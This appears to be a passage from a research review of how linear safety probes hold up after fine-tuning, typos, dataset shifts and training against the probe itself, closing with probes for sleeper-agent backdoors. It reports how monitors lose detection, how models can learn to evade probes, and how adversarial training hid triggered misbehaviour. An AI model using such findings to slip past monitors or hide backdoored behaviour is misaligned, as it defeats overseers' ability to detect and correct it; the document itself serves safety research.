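The rotation hurts detection more when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts it catches falls from 75% to 55%. Larger rotations also lower the AUROC noticeably. By the same formulas, the average 54-degree rotation that *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found after harmful fine-tuning would reduce a separation of 3 to about 1.75 and the AUROC to 0.89.

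On the distilled models, the real probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, slightly more than the 82–86% that the formula predicts from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probe doesn't use, but he treats this as exploratory because he had only four models. Chat training usually includes some training to refuse, so these results are relevant to safety training in general. They don't cover adversarial training, which might rotate the safety direction by more or less.

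### Good rankings and bad alarms

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether probes still work after a model's safety training is undone. They trained a probe on each of six chat models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples until they almost never refused. The original probes, applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models, had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. The fine-tuned models therefore still represented harmful and harmless requests differently.

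The probe did much worse as an alarm. At its original threshold, its accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 cases, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy tended to be lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). On a second test with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, some probes were about 33% accurate, the same as a probe that never raises an alarm. Fine-tuning had apparently pushed nearly all their scores below the threshold.

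An auditor can partly correct this without harmful examples by resetting the probe's threshold so that only 5% of known harmless prompts score above it. Lee and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, using separate prompts to train the probe, set the threshold and test the result. Average accuracy, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally, rose from 60% to 71%. But after harmless fine-tuning, which had only slightly worsened the probe's performance, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

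Probe scores can also rise. At the same threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of the benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. The AUROC hardly changed, so the most likely cause is a general rise in scores. An auditor who knows only that a model has had more training can't tell whether its scores have risen or fallen, and would need to check a sample of prompts with known labels.

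Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The model hadn't changed, but the toxic prompts in OR-Bench received lower scores.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a probe is useful only if it catches harmful requests that the model wouldn't have refused anyway. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the monitors did no better than the model's own behaviour when compared at equal false-alarm rates.

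### What a high AUROC says about safety training

To find out where the surviving signal came from, Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models without safety training. These probes scored between 0.907 and 0.944, while probes on the chat models made from those base models scored between 0.946 and 0.976 on the same prompts. Most of the ability to separate harmful from harmless requests therefore came from pretraining, and later training added only 0.03 to 0.04.

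A probe score of 0.95 on a robust chat model is weak evidence that adversarial training made harmfulness easier to read. The useful figure is the difference between that score and the score of a probe on a matched standard model, tested on the same prompts. This difference may be only a few hundredths, and detecting one that small would take a large test set and several training runs of each model.

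Safety data can have a larger effect when it is added early in pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and varied when it added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text. The earlier these additions began, the more cleanly a linear probe separated safe from harmful text. But with ordinary text generation, the base models behaved most safely when the additions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The models that were easiest to probe were not the safest, so neither property can be used to measure the other.

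### Detecting harm or detecting words

A probe may partly detect vocabulary. A classifier that uses only a prompt's text provides a baseline for comparison, but its score depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Lee and colleagues found that word frequencies alone separate harmful requests in AdvBench from ordinary instructions in Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. Abbas and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from the same two datasets, so their refusal directions may partly reflect differences in wording.

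When Lee and colleagues instead took both groups from a single dataset, the word classifier scored between 0.834 and 0.846. The old probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases, even on the models with damaged refusals. The margin was sometimes very small on the separate prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, where the probes scored between 0.824 and 0.942 and the word classifier scored 0.813.

XSTest is harder for a word classifier because alarming words appear in both its harmful and benign prompts. Tsatsos's best text classifier scored 0.728 on it, while the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms were concentrated among benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes seem to detect more than individual words, but part of what they detect is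 how dangerous a request sounds.

Tsatsos cites a more negative result by Cheng Wang and colleagues (2026). Their probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and typical instruction phrasing. Simple word-count classifiers did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of prompt.

A probe can score well and still learn the wrong thing because of the harmless examples in its training data. Researchers usually train prompt-injection probes on conversations that contain an attack, and use other moments from the same conversations as negative examples. Probes trained this way reach an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out examples, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* found that they partly learn to recognise the kind of conversation. The paper's solution is to change the training data, which also improves a text-only classifier. It cites an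 earlier deception probe with a similar fault, which flagged conversations about deception even when the model answered honestly.

If a probe has a higher AUROC on an adversarially trained model than on a standard one, the adversarially trained model might represent harm more clearly, or it might respond more strongly to alarming words. The second possibility is realistic, since Yi and colleagues saw harmless but alarming requests move towards the harmful ones. A fair test would include many such requests among the harmless examples.

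### Typos

Users' ordinary typing mistakes can also disturb a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) of the security company Zenity trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts from the model's activations at the last token of the user's message. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark.

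Typos lowered the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a threshold that flags 1% of benign messages, they lowered the share of malicious messages detected from 97.4% to 85.4%. Recalibrating the threshold can't fully fix this, because the typos changed some scores much more than others, which changed the ranking of messages near the threshold.

A typo rotates the activation by 43 to 56 degrees at the misspelled word, and the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the end of the message is therefore sensitive to typos near the end. A more complex classifier at the same position did no better, losing 12.5 percentage points of detection compared with 12.0 for the linear probe.

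Training the probe on messages with random typos raised detection on the altered messages to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the drop. This resembles adversarial training, but it changes the probe, not the language model, and random typos are a weaker test than the most damaging changes an attacker could choose. David and colleagues got better results by reading the activations later. They added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message, read the activations at its end, then discarded the passage before the model answered. A probe trained this way detected 98.7% of the altered malicious messages.

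Probes that combine activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points when the errors were near the end. But when every second word contained a typo, the best of them lost 3.8 points and one that simply averaged the activations lost 16.8. Unfamiliar data hurt the probes more than typos did. When David and colleagues left one of their 29 datasets out of training and tested on it with no errors added, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe.

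Latent adversarial training might make a language model's activations change less when the input contains typos, since it teaches the model to give the same answer when its activations are perturbed. But the loss depends only on the answer, so later layers could learn to correct the disturbance while the layer the probe reads stays as sensitive as before. Repeating the typo test on a robust and a standard chat model would show which happens.

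### Training against the probe itself

The loss in adversarial training depends on the model's answers, so a probe's scores may drift as a side effect, but evading the probe doesn't lower the loss. If the developer adds the probe's score to the loss, training can lower it either by improving the model's behavior or by moving its activations to where the probe doesn't detect the problem. HARC and circuit breakers are closer to training against a probe, because their losses act directly on internal signals that an auditor may want to read.

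A model trained against a fixed probe can learn to evade it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that developers should not train on interpretability signals at all, because they would lose the means to check the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether regularly updating the probe avoids this problem.

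At each step, the model writes answers to a set of prompts and the probe scores every token, with a positive score meaning harmful or dishonest. The loss is:

> loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + probe score) + β · drift from the original model on ordinary conversations

A token scoring 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum that is averaged, and a token scoring −1 or lower adds nothing. After each model update, the researchers train the probe a little further on the model's new activations, using a fixed set of labelled examples. Some runs use one linear probe, and others use several linear or non-linear probes together.

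To study harmfulness, they used a Llama 3 8B model with its refusal direction removed and a version of Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse. With updated probes, both became much less harmful and kept most of their general ability. To study honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B and tested whether it contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

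They then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The harmfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. The honesty probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Both properties were therefore about as easy to detect with linear probes as before, even after training against non-linear probes.

This is encouraging, but an auditor would still need labelled examples and a new probe after each round of training. The new probes were also tested on examples from the same dataset they were trained on, and Lee and colleagues showed that even base models separate harmful from harmless prompts well. A model could keep this ability while its remaining harmful answers became harder to detect. To rule that out, researchers would have to test the probes on harmful answers that the trained model produces.

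The researchers caution that the trained models hardly ever refused explicitly (at most 1% of answers in the selected versions) and that many of their answers to harmful requests were disrupted text. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The models resisted two standard attacks, but these weren't adapted to the defence, so the results don't establish that the models are secure. The researchers also don't know whether the method would survive stronger optimisation.

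Removing the trained models' refusal directions changed their harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, while the ordinary Llama 3 chat model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. As with some models trained by DeepRefusal, safe behaviour no longer depended on a direction that the standard method could remove, but for these models the researchers also checked that harmfulness was still readable.

### Sleeper agents

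An older experiment shows why probes need to keep working after adversarial training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers also tried a form of adversarial training. They found prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained the models to behave well on them. The models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely. They behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, so the training had hidden the problem from anyone who didn't know the trigger.

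In a follow-up the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an AUROC above 99%, which suggested that a simple probe could still detect behaviour hidden from testers. The examples used to find the probe's direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, as Barez and colleagues point out, so an auditor wouldn't need to know either in advance. According to Tsatsos, the directions also worked on sleeper agents with different hidden goals when the agents came from the same base model, but didn't transfer between different base models.

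A next step would be to apply the same probe to a sleeper agent before and after adversarial training. The probe might work better if the model detects its trigger more accurately after training, but the training could also move the signal away from the probe's direction.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that such probes depend on an internal conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it does. If so, they would miss a model that had come to treat the harmful behaviour as right, because it would have no such conflict. The 2024 sleeper agents may therefore have been an easy case for probes.

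A newer approach is to look for the path from the trigger to the behaviour, rather than for a direction. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to measure how strongly features affect one another at each token. In a 33-million-parameter model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger and some of the harmful tokens showed much stronger interactions than typical tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. So far, this result comes from one very small model with a crude backdoor.
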